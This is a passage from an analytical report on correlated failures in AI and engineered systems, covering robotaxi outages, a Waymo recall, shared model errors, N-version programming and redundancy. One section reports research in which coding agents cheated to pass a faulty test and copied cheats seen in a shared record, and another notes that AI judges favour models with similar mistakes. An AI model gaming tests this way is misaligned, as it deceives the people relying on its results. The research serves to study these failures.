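Pulling over is a better fallback than stopping in a lane, and Waymo used this fallback in December after pausing its service. But a central order to park requires a working link to the cars. If that link has failed, each car has to find a safe place by itself.

A draft mandatory standard completed in China in June would require a driving system to handle an unreliable connection or a failure of remote assistance with its own onboard systems, according to ifeng's July commentary. This would have helped in Wuhan if a lost connection stopped the cars there. But continuing to drive would be the wrong response to a fault in the driving software, because a hundred cars with faulty software are more dangerous moving than standing still. A car therefore needs to detect the cause of a problem, and ideally whether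 the rest of the fleet is also having problems, before it can select a good fallback.

Stopped cars could do more damage in a disaster, when people and emergency crews need the roads most. Philip Koopman, an expert on autonomous technology at Carnegie Mellon University, thinks that, after the blackout, regulators should demand some proof that robotaxis will cope with an earthquake. "Regulators are derelict" if they don't, he said in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025). An earthquake could combine all the problems of the San Francisco and Wuhan cases, with dark traffic signals, dead phone networks, closed roads and nowhere to charge.

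### One flaw in 3,871 cars

A fleet can also share a flaw that keeps its cars moving when they should stop. In June 2026 Waymo recalled the driving systems of nearly 4,000 cars because the cars could enter and drive at speed through closed freeway construction zones. This case involves the AI more directly than the stoppages do, because the software either failed to recognise the construction zone or gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards.

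In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), filed with the US road safety regulator, Waymo estimates that 100% of the 3,871 recalled systems have the defect. Every car that could use freeways without a driver ran software with the same weakness, whereas in a recall for a worn brake part, only some of the cars may be faulty.

The filing also shows how long such a flaw can stay hidden. Waymo reviewed six events in Phoenix, one on April 11 and five on April 19, in which its cars had driven past ramp closure signs. It restricted freeway driving until it had improved how the cars recognised and responded to closures. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day and decided on a recall on June 8.

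These events involved a tiny share of the fleet. A shared flaw has no effect until a car meets the conditions that trigger it, so thousands of cars can drive for weeks without revealing it. Seven cars failed on one day, which suggests how quickly the number of failures can rise when several cars meet similar conditions.

The remedy is a software change and new operating procedures, which Waymo had not yet deployed when it filed the report on June 17. Since the company owns all the cars, it can apply the fix without tracing owners or waiting for them to visit a garage. The same arrangement would let a bad update put a new flaw in every car, which is one reason to release software in stages.

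Keeping the cars off freeways was a kind of fallback, and much less disruptive than stopping them, because the fleet lost part of its service but no car had to halt in a lane. Waymo could do this because it had time to meet and decide, which nobody had in Wuhan.

### A thin public record

Four stoppages and a recall are too few to estimate how often fleets fail together, and they include only failures that people noticed. A fleet that loses its servers for a minute at 4 a.m. may leave no public record.

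The most detailed account of the December blackout comes from Waymo, which has an interest in presenting it as an extraordinary event that its cars mostly handled well. Anduril's account of the drone boats has the same weakness, and neither Baidu nor the city of Wuhan appears to have published an explanation of the failure there. Public databases don't supply the missing information. The AI Incident Database's *Entity* page for Baidu lists Wuhan as Incident 1460, with three reports, and OECD's *Baidu Robotaxi System Failure Strands Passengers in Wuhan* (2026) is an AI-generated summary.

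There seems to be no common public record of how many machines stopped in each fleet, for how long and why. After the data centres left the Virginia grid in July, PJM could report how many megawatts each wave had removed and how many minutes recovery took. A similar report on a robotaxi stoppage would give how many cars were on the road, how many stopped in each minute, how long they waited for remote help, and which ones blocked a lane.

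## Why do AI components make the same mistakes?

Waymo's 3,871 recalled driving systems had the same weakness because they ran the same software. But AI components from different companies can also make the same mistakes. Similar training can give them similar blind spots, or one misleading signal can reach all of them. Both produce common-cause failures. One component can also copy another's error, which produces a cascade.

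*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes "monoculture collapse", in which agents built on similar models fail on the same inputs, from "conformity bias", in which agents reinforce each other's errors. In both cases, an operator sees many components giving the same wrong answer, but cutting the links between components would stop only conformity bias.

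Most measurements of shared mistakes come from language models, because researchers can easily collect and mark their answers. There is less evidence on cameras and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses), although these matter more for networks that act on the physical world.

### Measuring shared errors

Two good classifiers agree most of the time simply because both are usually right. A useful measure has to remove this effect. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, start from a measure called error consistency:

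k = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

Here c_obs is the share of cases in which both models are right or both are wrong. The share expected from independent models is c_exp = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂), where a₁ and a₂ are their accuracies. k is 0 if the models err independently and 1 if they are always right or wrong together.

Suppose two air-defence classifiers each sort 100 radar tracks into four categories, and each gets 90 right. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on about one track. Suppose instead that both are wrong on six. Each is then wrong alone on four, and both are right on the other 86. They are both right or both wrong on 92 tracks, so c_obs is 0.92. Independent errors would give a c_exp of 0.82, so k is 0.10/0.18, or about 0.56.

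Error consistency doesn't measure whether two models give the same wrong answer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) instead measures how often two models agree when both are wrong. If the two classifiers choose the same wrong category for five of their six shared errors, their agreement rate is 83%. If they chose at random among three wrong categories, the expected rate would be 33%.

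Goel and colleagues combined the two ideas in a measure called CAPA (Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement). It uses the same formula as k but counts agreement on the answer itself. The classifiers agree on 86 + 5 = 91 tracks, and independent classifiers would agree on about 81.3, so CAPA is about 0.52. The full version also uses the probability that each model assigns to each possible answer.

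### Language models

Kim and colleagues used the answers that two public leaderboards had collected.

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Agreement when both are wrong | Agreement by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| HuggingFace | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

The 60% figure applies only to the 71 models on Helm, but summaries sometimes attach it to all of the more than 350 models in the study, as Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* does.

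Models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more errors, but accuracy mattered more than company. The regression for Helm predicts that when two models of average accuracy from different companies are both wrong, they give the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. If both models are one standard deviation more accurate, the prediction rises to about 74%. Coming from the same company adds only about two percentage points.

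Buying models from different companies doesn't guarantee that they will make different mistakes either. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement that the two models were related.

Goel and colleagues found the same trend with CAPA. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those in its group from other developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. Question difficulty did not seem to explain this, since similarity rose only slightly on harder questions.

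Mistakes in the answer key could explain part of the trend. If the key is wrong about a question, two good models may both give the right answer, and the researchers will count this as a shared error. Such questions make up a larger share of the apparent errors as models improve. But a faulty key would not explain why classifiers or programs in other kinds of study also fail together.

Nobody has established why better models make more similar mistakes. Overlapping training data and similar training methods are plausible reasons. Goel and colleagues found a stronger trend among models further trained to follow instructions, and some evidence that changing the architecture may not be enough to make models differ.

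Both studies used models that are now old, but newer work also suggests that models make the same mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models failed a multiple-choice question, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. That figure isn't directly comparable with those of Kim and colleagues, because the questions and options differ.

AI can also introduce shared errors into the ordinary software it writes. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) tested 48 programs that AI agents had written to do the same job, using various models, programming languages and agent software. Most of the programs never failed, but those that did tended to fail on the same inputs. There were 429 coincident failures, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently. A power company could therefore install two controllers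 that contain no AI and still have the same flaw in both, because AI agents wrote their software.

### Vision models

*Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (2021) warned that engineers can't assume neural networks that process images will make errors independently. More recent experiments show that changing a network's design may do little to make its errors more independent.

*Ten Architectures, One Error* (2026) compared ten kinds of model on hyperspectral images, which record many wavelengths of light at each point. On average, two models' sets of misclassified pixels overlapped by 47%. Among the four strongest models, which had very different designs, the overlap was 54%. Of the pixels that at least one model misclassified, 30% were misclassified by seven or more models.

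In one run, all ten models misclassified the same 1,779 pixels. Almost all belonged to two of the classes, which the models confused because of their wavelengths rather than their position in the image. Errors made by only one model were scattered across the scene. The models differed in design, but all used the same ambiguous measurements.

Running one model several times gives even less variety. *VLMs Trace Without Tracking* (2026) tested whether models that read images and text could follow a path through a picture and report a sequence of eight colours. Each model was given each image three times. When two runs of one model both failed on an image, they gave the same wrong sequence in 42% to 74% of cases, depending on the model. There are so many possible sequences that chance would rarely produce such a match.

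### Is one model everywhere always worse?

Researchers call the widespread use of one algorithm an algorithmic monoculture, after fields planted with a single crop. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) traces the formal theory to a 2021 paper by Kleinberg and Raghavan. They showed that each decision-maker may do best by adopting the same scoring rule, even though the resulting correlated failures can leave everyone worse off. Later researchers added the component-sharing hypothesis, that systems built from the same models or data tend to fail the same people.

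In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) have since concluded that in areas such as hiring, lending and criminal justice, monoculture is less of a problem than many suppose. They doubt, for example, that it makes people more likely to be shut out everywhere.

Kim and colleagues' simulated job market shows why this is disputed. Twenty firms each picked a language model at random to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with the 0.3% (0.75²⁰) expected if the firms had ranked people at random. But some applicants may have been poorly qualified, in which case the firms were right to agree.

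Whether sharing one AI model is riskier than using independent models in a physical network depends on how many simultaneous failures the network can tolerate. Suppose ten sites each have a 1% chance of failing on a given day. An average of 0.1 sites fail per day whether the sites share one model or run ten independent ones. With independent models, at least one site fails on 9.6% of days, while with a shared model, failures happen on only 1% of days but affect all ten sites at once.

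| The network collapses if it loses | Ten independent models | One shared model |
|---|---|---|
| One site or more | 9.6% of days | 1% of days |
| Two sites or more | 0.4% of days | 1% of days |
| Four sites or more | 0.0002% of days | 1% of days |

If losing even one site would make the network collapse, the shared model is the better choice. But spare capacity reduces the risk of collapse much more with independent models. A network that can survive three failures is about 5,000 times as likely to collapse with the shared model as with independent ones. Real models fall between these extremes, since even those from different companies share many errors.

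### Two sensors, one scene

Cars often carry both cameras and lidar because the two sensors have different weaknesses. In *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026) tested how well each sensor compensates for the other's weaknesses. They ran a camera-only detector and a lidar-only detector on the same street scenes and recorded which of them found each of 187,544 objects.

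The camera detector missed 53.6% of the objects and the lidar detector missed 39.8%. If these misses were independent, both detectors would have missed the same 21.3% of the objects, but they both missed the same 31.2%. On the scale used for the two air-defence classifiers, this gives an error consistency of about 0.39.

Both sensors get less information about faraway objects, so distance is an obvious cause of shared misses. But the sensors also shared more misses than expected among objects at similar distances.

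| Distance from the car | Both would miss if independent | Both missed |
|---|---|---|
| 0–10 m | 2.9% | 5.2% |
| 10–30 m | 13.2% | 19.7% |
| 30–50 m | 26.6% | 35.2% |
| Over 50 m | 47.9% | 58.3% |

Some objects are hard for both sensors to detect for other reasons, such as being small or partly hidden. Both detectors missed 82% of distant pedestrians who returned few laser pulses.

These rates don't measure how often a robotaxi fails to see things, because the count includes distant and partly hidden objects, and a car can track an object over many images and combine its sensors' data before deciding what is there. Using both sensors also helped a good deal, since only lidar found 22.4% of the objects and only the camera found 8.6%. But multiplying the two miss rates would underestimate how often both sensors miss the same object, especially close to the car. The comparison did not include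 radar.

Faults can also enter where a car combines its sensors' data. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) points out that fusion programs often assume the sensors' errors are independent, which fails when a fault occurs before the data reach the program. If the car's record of a sensor's direction is wrong by one degree, an object 50 metres away appears almost 90 centimetres from its true position. A software delay of 0.2 seconds misplaces an object approaching at 20 metres per second by four metres. In both cases, the sensor can appear to be working normally.

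### One false signal, many receivers

Satellite navigation can mislead machines that have no hardware, software or owner in common. A receiver works out its position by comparing the arrival times of signals from at least four satellites. These signals are very faint when they reach the ground, so a jammer can drown them out with noise, and nearby receivers lose their position. A spoofer broadcasts imitation signals that make receivers calculate a false position.

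A simple spoofer can give every receiver in range the same false position. Suppose it imitates the signals a receiver would pick up at an airport. If one ship is 20 km farther from the transmitter than another, every signal reaches it about 67 microseconds later. Because the delay is the same for every signal, the ship's receiver treats it as an error in its own clock. Both ships' receivers, working as designed, therefore calculate that they are at the airport.

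In June 2025, during the fighting between Israel and Iran, the shipping-data company Windward reported that interference was affecting nearly 1,000 ships a day in and around the Gulf. Two tankers, the Front Eagle and the Adalynn, collided near the Strait of Hormuz on June 17. Some suspected the interference played a part, but the UAE's energy ministry blamed a navigational misjudgement aboard one of the ships.

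This was a failure of conventional electronics, and crews could still look out of the window or check their radar. A fleet of AI-driven boats would be at greater risk if its software treated the satellite position as certain. Using a different AI model on each boat would not help if every model made that assumption. The false signal would also cause errors in any clocks set by the satellites.

### Copying other agents

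AI components can act alike without copying one another. The ECB's simulated investors, for example, learned separately to withdraw their money too often. To show copying, an experimenter must change what one component can see of another while keeping everything else the same.

Vaid studied programming agents that could pass a faulty test only by cheating. In networks of 256 agents, cheating was common only among agents with a cheating neighbour. All the agents ran the same model, so differences in training can't explain this pattern.

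Vaid also varied how the agents' shared record marked the cheat. Agents copied it most when the record marked it as accepted. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents who then saw one in the record still cheated. Adding a note that an audit had reversed a cheat's acceptance reduced copying only from 96% to 68%.

The agents probably copied cheats for two reasons. They may have taken the word "accepted" as permission, and they often gave it as their reason. Seeing a cheat also showed them a method that passes the test, which would explain why many copied rejected cheats too. The effect could carry over to a new problem in the same conversation, where 70% of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figure dropped to 39%.

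Only 7% of these agents had cheated when working alone, so tests of single agents would have made the model look much safer than it was in a group. Similar training and copying can therefore reinforce each other, because identical agents are likely to respond to a bad example in the same way. Other models may respond differently. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat in Vaid's tests, but Vaid cites another team that found that an earlier version, Claude Opus 4.7, copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

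### Which layouts spread errors?

Xie and colleagues tested how the layout of a team of agents affects the spread of an error. In each of six common software frameworks for such teams, they gave one agent an outdated notice about a change of data source. In five of the frameworks, every agent ended up relying on the notice, even in some teams that included a reviewer.

In teams with a central agent, errors spread much further when they started in that agent. In the two frameworks with this layout, an error planted in the central agent reached all the others. An error planted in an ordinary worker reached only 9.7% of agents in one framework and 15.9% in the other, because it could spread only if the central agent accepted it.

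*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) covers a larger comparison of 260 combinations of model, layout and set of tasks. The last column of the table is calculated from the average success rates.

| Layout | Tasks completed | "Error amplification" in the agents' logs | Failures relative to one agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 46.6% | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| Separate agents, outputs joined at the end | 37.0% | 17.2 | 1.18 |
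| Agents that debate with one another | 47.7% | 7.8 | 0.98 |
| Agents under a coordinator | 46.3% | 4.4 | 1.01 |
| A coordinator plus some direct messages | 45.2% | 5.1 | 1.03 |

The figure of 17.2 estimates how much extra work the agents' coordination problems caused, not how much more often separate agents failed. In the study, failed tasks increased by a factor of about 1.1 to 1.3. The separate agents sent each other no messages, so they could not have copied each other's errors. They did badly because the last step joined their outputs without checking them.

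Both experiments suggest that a central agent can stop errors made by the agents around it, but that its own errors are the most dangerous. The Patriot command post was in a similar position in 2003, when it could question a battery's false missile track or give that track more authority.

These experiments used language agents working on software and office tasks as a stand-in for networks of sensors and effectors, so their percentages should not be applied to launchers or data centres. The experiments are more relevant to systems in which AI agents read one another's reports, such as a threat-analysis program that summarises other programs' conclusions.

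### Why agreement is weak evidence

A second opinion is worth less if it may repeat the first one's mistake, as with the Patriot batteries in 2003. The air-defence classifiers, each right 90% of the time on its own, illustrate how much less.

| Relationship between the two classifiers | Chance that a label is wrong when both agree on it |
|---|---|
| Independent errors | 0.4% |
| Both wrong on six tracks, with the same label on five | 5.5% |
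| Identical copies | 10% |

In the middle row, the classifiers agree on 91 labels, of which 5 are wrong. Their agreement still cuts the chance of error from 10% to 5.5%, but an operator who assumed their errors were independent would put that chance at about one-fourteenth of its true value. Gradient Institute points out that a shared failure looks to the operator like successful confirmation.

Using one AI model to check another has the same weakness. Kim and colleagues found that models acting as judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, because a judge marks a wrong answer as right if it would have made the same mistake. Even after adjusting for accuracy, Goel and colleagues found that all nine judges they tested favoured models that made mistakes similar to their own. In one of their examples, a judge from the Qwen family rated a smaller Qwen model 71% correct and a Llama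 model 67% correct, although the Qwen model had scored 41% and the Llama model 51% on multiple-choice questions with known answers.

Adding more models does not necessarily solve the problem. For 98.4% of the questions about Colombian law, at least one of 15 models was right, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

Nagao and Machida (2026), in *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, define "coverage" as the share of cases in which at least one model is right, and show that no voting rule can exceed it. For the camera and lidar detectors, coverage was 68.8%. A vote between them could not find the other 31.2% of objects, because neither detector had reported them. A system that combined the raw data before deciding might find some of these objects, since two signals too faint to detect separately can be detectable together.

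## Do backups, voting and diversity help?

Voting corrects an error only if most of the voters don't share it. Much of the evidence about shared errors comes from conventional systems, such as safety equipment on oil platforms and programs written by people. Researchers have recently run similar experiments on programs written by AI.

### Two votes out of three

Suppose three radars, each with its own classifier, judge whether a track is a missile, and the launcher follows any two that agree. If each of these channels is wrong with probability p, independently of the others, the vote is wrong only when at least two channels are:

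3p²(1 − p) + p³ = 3p² − 2p³.

At p = 0.01 this is about 0.0003, so the vote fails about a thirtieth as often as one channel.

The third channel is there because two can guard well against only one kind of error. Suppose each channel misses 1% of real missiles and mistakes 1% of friendly aircraft for missiles.

| Rule for firing | Missiles missed | Friendly aircraft fired at |
|---|---|---|
| One channel alone | 1% | 1% |
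| Either of two channels | 0.01% | 2% |
| Both of two channels | 2% | 0.01% |
| Any two of three channels | 0.03% | 0.03% |

These figures assume independent errors. The usual correction is the beta-factor model, in which a fraction β of each channel's failures strikes all the channels at once. The chance that a two-out-of-three vote fails is then approximately

βp + 3[(1 − β)p]².

If p is 0.01 and a tenth of failures are shared, the probability that the vote fails is 0.001 + 0.00024, or about 0.0012. This is about four times what it would be if all failures were independent.

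Extra channels do little to reduce shared failures. If failures were independent, a three-out-of-five vote would fail 0.00001 of the time. With β at 0.1, it fails about 0.00101 of the time, and no number of channels can bring that below βp, which is 0.001. The model slightly overestimates how often large groups fail, because some shared faults disable two or three channels and leave the rest working.

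Engineers have often assumed too low a value for β. Hauge, Hoem and colleagues (2015), in *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems*, reviewed about 12,000 maintenance reports from six oil and gas installations. They recommended values of 11% to 20%, whereas the industry's data handbook had given 5% to 7%, depending on the equipment. For fire and gas detectors, the figure rose from 7% to 15%. If each detector fails 1% of the time, a two-out-of-three vote fails nearly 80% more often with β at 15% than at 7%.

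The shared failures came from common designs, harsh surroundings and maintenance. Some installations had no shared failures for certain types of equipment, while others had many, so β depends partly on how people run a site.

### One flight plan, two computers

On August 28, 2023, a single flight plan stopped both the main computer and the backup that processed flight plans for British air traffic control. Neither computer used AI. The UK Civil Aviation Authority's *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc's Flight Planning System Failure* (2024), written by an outside panel, describes how this happened.

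The flight plan, from Los Angeles to Paris, was valid. The software had to find the part of the route that crossed UK airspace. It found the entry point, then looked for an exit point that also appeared in the airline's original plan. The two best candidates did not, because a European system had added them later. The software then tried Deauville in northern France, whose code is DVL, and matched it to a DVL in the original plan that was in fact Devil's Lake in North Dakota.

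The aircraft now seemed to leave UK airspace long before it entered. The software treated this as corrupt data and disconnected itself, as designed, so that no false data would reach the controllers. The backup took over, received the same plan and disconnected for the same reason. The whole sequence took about 20 seconds.

Staff then had to type in flight plans by hand, at about 60 an hour instead of the usual 800 or so. NATS, which runs the service, limited flights until the evening. The failure affected more than 700,000 passengers and others, and probably cost between £75 million and £100 million. Nobody reported a safety incident resulting directly from the failure, so disconnecting protected the controllers from bad data.

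The two computers had separate rooms, power supplies and data feeds to guard against a fire or a power cut, but both ran the same software on the same type of hardware. For this fault, β was effectively 1. NATS and the manufacturer, Frequentis Comsoft, told the panel that the backup was mainly for hardware failures. By that standard it was a good backup, since the system had processed over 15 million flight plans without this problem occurring.

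The bad plan also blocked the repair because it stayed at the front of the queue. Each time engineers reconnected the system, the plan arrived again and shut it down. NATS took more than four hours to ask the manufacturer for help. The manufacturer estimated that it then took at most 30 minutes to find the solution, which was to move the plan to another queue.

A second program by a different team might have prevented the failure. NATS's design document required the software to cope with duplicate codes, but the manufacturer's programmers left out the necessary logic, which another team might have included. NATS replied that developing and checking different software is expensive. It uses different software for its most safety-critical systems, such as radar and radio, but said it knew of no other country's service that did so for flight plans. The panel recommended that NATS review this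 policy.

A cheaper remedy would have been to keep the backup from processing a flight plan that had just stopped the main computer. NATS argued that the software could not tell whether one plan was bad or many, and the manufacturer added that setting a plan aside could corrupt later updates to it. The panel still thought the system should have isolated the plan, and the manufacturer agreed, with hindsight, that the design should have prevented the plan from reaching the backup. The panel's argument is stronger because the risk of mishandling one flight was small compared with losing all automatic processing.

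The European rocket Ariane 5 had failed in a similar way on its first flight in 1996. *When Failure is an Option* (Downer, 2009) recounts that the rocket's guidance software produced a number too large for the computer to handle. The computer and its identical backup shut down within milliseconds of each other, and the rocket broke up. A network with two copies of one AI classifier has the same weakness if both copies receive the same misleading image.

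### Twenty-seven programs

N-version programming is meant to prevent such failures. Several teams write the same program separately, all the versions run at once, and the system uses the majority answer. In the 1980s its supporters generally assumed that programs written separately would fail independently.

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a simple anti-missile program, which reads simulated radar reflections and decides whether to launch an interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the work with one another. After each program had passed 200 tests, Knight and Leveson ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a trusted program.

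Six of the programs never failed, and each of the others was right more than 99% of the time. But two or more programs failed on the same input substantially more often than they would have if their failures were independent, and on some inputs eight failed together. Even if every program had failed on 1% of inputs, more than any of them did, independent failures would have caused eight programs to fail together only about once in 5,000 repeats of the whole experiment.

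Knight and Leveson suspected that people make the same mistakes because some parts of a problem are harder than others. When they asked the students which parts had given them the most trouble, the answers were surprisingly similar.

Supporters of N-version programming attacked the experiment. Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that some critics had described it inaccurately. The experiment did have limits, since the programmers were students, most had only a few months of work experience, and all wrote in Pascal. Knight and Leveson wrote that engineers should use the method with care and allow for shared errors when calculating its reliability. They did not conclude that it was useless.

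Voting can still help when failures are not independent. Downer cites experiments in which combining different designs was safer than using identical copies, though less safe than it would have been if the designs had failed independently.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* measures that gap by repeating the 1986 experiment with the same launch problem and 48 programs written by AI agents. On average, a single program failed on 387 of a million inputs, while a majority vote among three failed on 131, about two-thirds fewer.

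If the programs had failed independently, voting would have removed almost all of these failures. The 1,128 pairs among the 48 programs would then have produced about 115 shared failures in total. A trio contains three pairs, so a typical trio would have failed on about 115 × 3/1,128 ≈ 0.3 inputs.

Much of the benefit also came from outvoting one bad program, which failed on 10,469 inputs and caused more than half of all failures. The other 47 programs failed on an average of 173 inputs each, not far above the 131 for trios.

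Voting helped much less when several programs made the same mistake. One part of the task was to check whether three radar points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs used the circle that passes through all three points, but a smaller circle can sometimes contain them. The error appeared in all three programming languages and in programs by several AI agents. In the worst trios, at least two of the three programs failed together on 419 inputs.

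### Voting among AI models

In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) tested a wider range of tasks. Twelve language models wrote programs for 224 contest problems in five programming languages. The researchers discarded programs that failed three basic tests, then simulated majority votes among the rest.

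Voting raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.90 with three programs and to 0.91 with five. To judge how much shared errors had reduced this gain, the study divided it by the gain that independent failures would have brought.

| Programs in the vote | Share of the possible gain, three programs | Share of the possible gain, five programs |
|---|---|---|
| All from one model | 27% | 24% |
| From at least two models | 44% | 44% |
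| All in one language | 37% | 37% |
| In at least two languages | 44% | 44% |

Mixing models helped most, and mixing languages helped somewhat. Changing the prompt, for instance by requesting an unconventional solution, made little difference.

Manual checks of some of the faulty programs showed that different failure patterns could come from the same fault. For one problem, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most shared one fault. Programs also seemed to fail together more often on boundary cases, such as the largest permitted input, though this may be partly because there were more boundary tests. If the pattern holds elsewhere, voting gives the least protection in unusual conditions, when networks of sensors and effectors need it most.

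Mixing models can lower reliability when some are weaker than others. The most reliable pair, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-OSS, scored 0.97 when their programs voted together, but GPT-OSS scored 0.98 alone, and no combination scored higher. The study left out the largest commercial models, so these scores are weak evidence about the best systems of late 2026, but weaker models can outvote a stronger one at any level of ability.

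A majority vote can be less accurate than its best member even when errors are independent. Suppose one classifier is wrong 1% of the time and two others are each wrong 10% of the time. The majority is wrong about 1.2% of the time, so the best classifier would do better alone. If its error rate stays at 1%, voting helps only when the other two are each wrong less than about 9% of the time.

An operator can avoid this drawback by acting on the best model's output and using the other models only to flag possible errors. Knight and Leveson describe a Swedish railway system that used two programs to control signals and turned the lights red whenever they disagreed, so the weaker program could stop a train but not send one down the wrong track. This works where stopping is safe. A missile battery under attack can't safely stop, so it would need a person with enough time to settle the disagreement.

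### What counts as a real difference?

Two channels can differ in one respect and be identical in another, so a designer has to ask what each difference protects against.

| What differs | What it can protect against | What the channels may still share |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware and location | Fire, power cuts, worn parts | Software and input |
| AI model and training data | Mistakes peculiar to one model | Similar data from the internet, the same ambiguous sensor readings |
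| Sensor physics | Glare that blinds a camera but not a radar | Distance, hidden objects, bad weather |
| Method, such as a fixed rule beside a neural network | Errors peculiar to learned classifiers | A wrong measurement |
| Supplier and maintenance team | A bad update or a company's outage | Parts or cloud services from the same third company |

Sensors that work on different physical principles are probably the best starting point for networks that act on the world, because different models can't recover information that their shared sensor never recorded. Downer notes that aircraft sometimes measure altitude by air pressure, radar and satellite navigation, which have different weaknesses. Likewise, an infrared sensor would help a missile battery more than another radar of the same type, which may repeat the first one's error, as may have happened to the Patriot crews in 2003.

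Sensors that rely on different physics still share the same surroundings, so they can fail together, as Cao's camera and lidar detectors often did. In 1982 volcanic ash stopped all four engines of a British Airways Boeing 747 over the Indian Ocean, and it might well have stopped four engines from different makers too. The crew restarted the engines after the aircraft dropped out of the cloud. The aviation industry had thought such a failure so unlikely that it taught pilots to treat signs of it as an instrument fault.

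Using a model from a different supplier may also add less diversity than expected, because models from different companies share many errors. A buyer therefore needs to test the candidate models on the same hard cases and count the errors they share. Gradient Institute recommends adding other kinds of checks, such as human review and fixed rules. A rule that slow-moving tracks can't trigger a launch would not have a neural network's blind spots, but it would still fail if the radar reported the wrong speed.

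Channels with no wires between them can still fail together if the same people maintain them. Downer describes a Lockheed airliner whose three engines were serviced by the same staff. They refitted the oil lines on each engine without the rings that prevent leaks, and several engines then failed. An AI network could have a similar weakness if one team updated three different classifiers on the same night with the same mislabelled data.

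Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, conclude that experiments cannot justify the assumption that very reliable channels fail independently. Downer says US regulators require critical parts of an airliner to fail no more than once in a billion hours, which is about 114,000 years. Engineers can't test for that long, so they test each part for less time and multiply the failure rates. Two parts that each fail on one flight in 10,000 would both fail on one flight in 100 million, but only if their failures are independent. If just 1% of their failures are shared, they fail together about once in a million flights.

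### When extra parts make things worse

A more basic objection is that adding protection can increase the danger. Sagan, who studied close calls with US nuclear weapons, argues this in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, his 2004 article on guards at nuclear sites. An added part can bring a fault that defeats the whole system, as when a new guard is working for terrorists. People may also make less effort because they expect someone else to act, or take bigger risks because they feel safer.

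Downer gives an example of how adding parts can do harm. Suppose each engine on an aircraft has a one in ten chance of failing during a flight, and one in ten of those failures is an explosion that destroys the aircraft. If no engine explodes, the aircraft can fly on one engine. With two engines, the chance of losing the aircraft is 2.8%. With four, the chance rises to 3.9% because twice as many engines can explode, even though it is almost impossible for all four to stop.

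A sensor is like one of these engines if it can cause a launch by itself. Suppose ten radars each mistake 1% of friendly aircraft for missiles, independently. If any one of them can trigger a launch, the network fires at 9.6% of friendly aircraft. If at least two must agree, it fires at 0.4%. So Sagan's objection applies strongly to the first network and much less to the second, although the second would fire at more than 0.4% if the radars tended to make the same mistakes.

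Redundancy can also hide faults. In 1995 US regulators criticised a rudder control on the Boeing 737 because its backup part was so rarely used that it could fail without anyone noticing. Voting can hide faults too. If one of three channels has stopped working and the rule still requires two votes, both remaining channels must be right. If each working channel has a 1% chance of being wrong, the vote's failure rate rises from 0.03% to about 2%, which is worse than using a single working channel. The launcher might behave normally for months like this. Operators can prevent this by testing idle parts and displaying every disagreement between channels, even when the majority vote resolves it.

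The equipment that manages the backups can fail too. In 1989 one engine of a British Midland airliner caught fire near Kegworth in England, and the pilot shut down the other one. Downer writes that investigators suspected a miswired warning system. The aircraft had two engines but only one system to show which had failed. A program that counts the votes of three classifiers is a similar single point of failure in an AI network, so it needs to be simple enough for engineers to check thoroughly.

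Redundancy can encourage risk-taking, as the early enthusiasm for N-version programming shows. According to Knight and Leveson, some supporters argued that each program could be less reliable if several voted, and one paper even suggested buying programs by mail order from hobbyists. If a tenth of failures are shared, letting each channel fail 3% of the time instead of 1% makes a two-out-of-three vote fail about four times as often.

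It is harder to say how much people slacken when they have backup. *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (Bunn, 2004), a reply to Sagan, shows that the effect of adding guards depends heavily on how much slackening is assumed. In Sagan's illustration, each added guard takes 15 percentage points off everyone's effectiveness, so a force of six is useless. If each new guard instead reduces the others' effectiveness by 5% of its current level, the force soon becomes almost 100% effective. Neither figure came from data. Bunn adds that a larger force can make guards more effective, since guards who expect to be overrun may flee, and that it allows two people to watch each other.

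A simulation in *How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) supports part of Sagan's case. Adding guards backfired when infiltrators became more likely and supervision did not keep up, and slacking made this worse. Taking extra risks did not by itself make the system backfire, but it left the system more exposed to an infiltrator. These results also depend on the equations chosen for the model.

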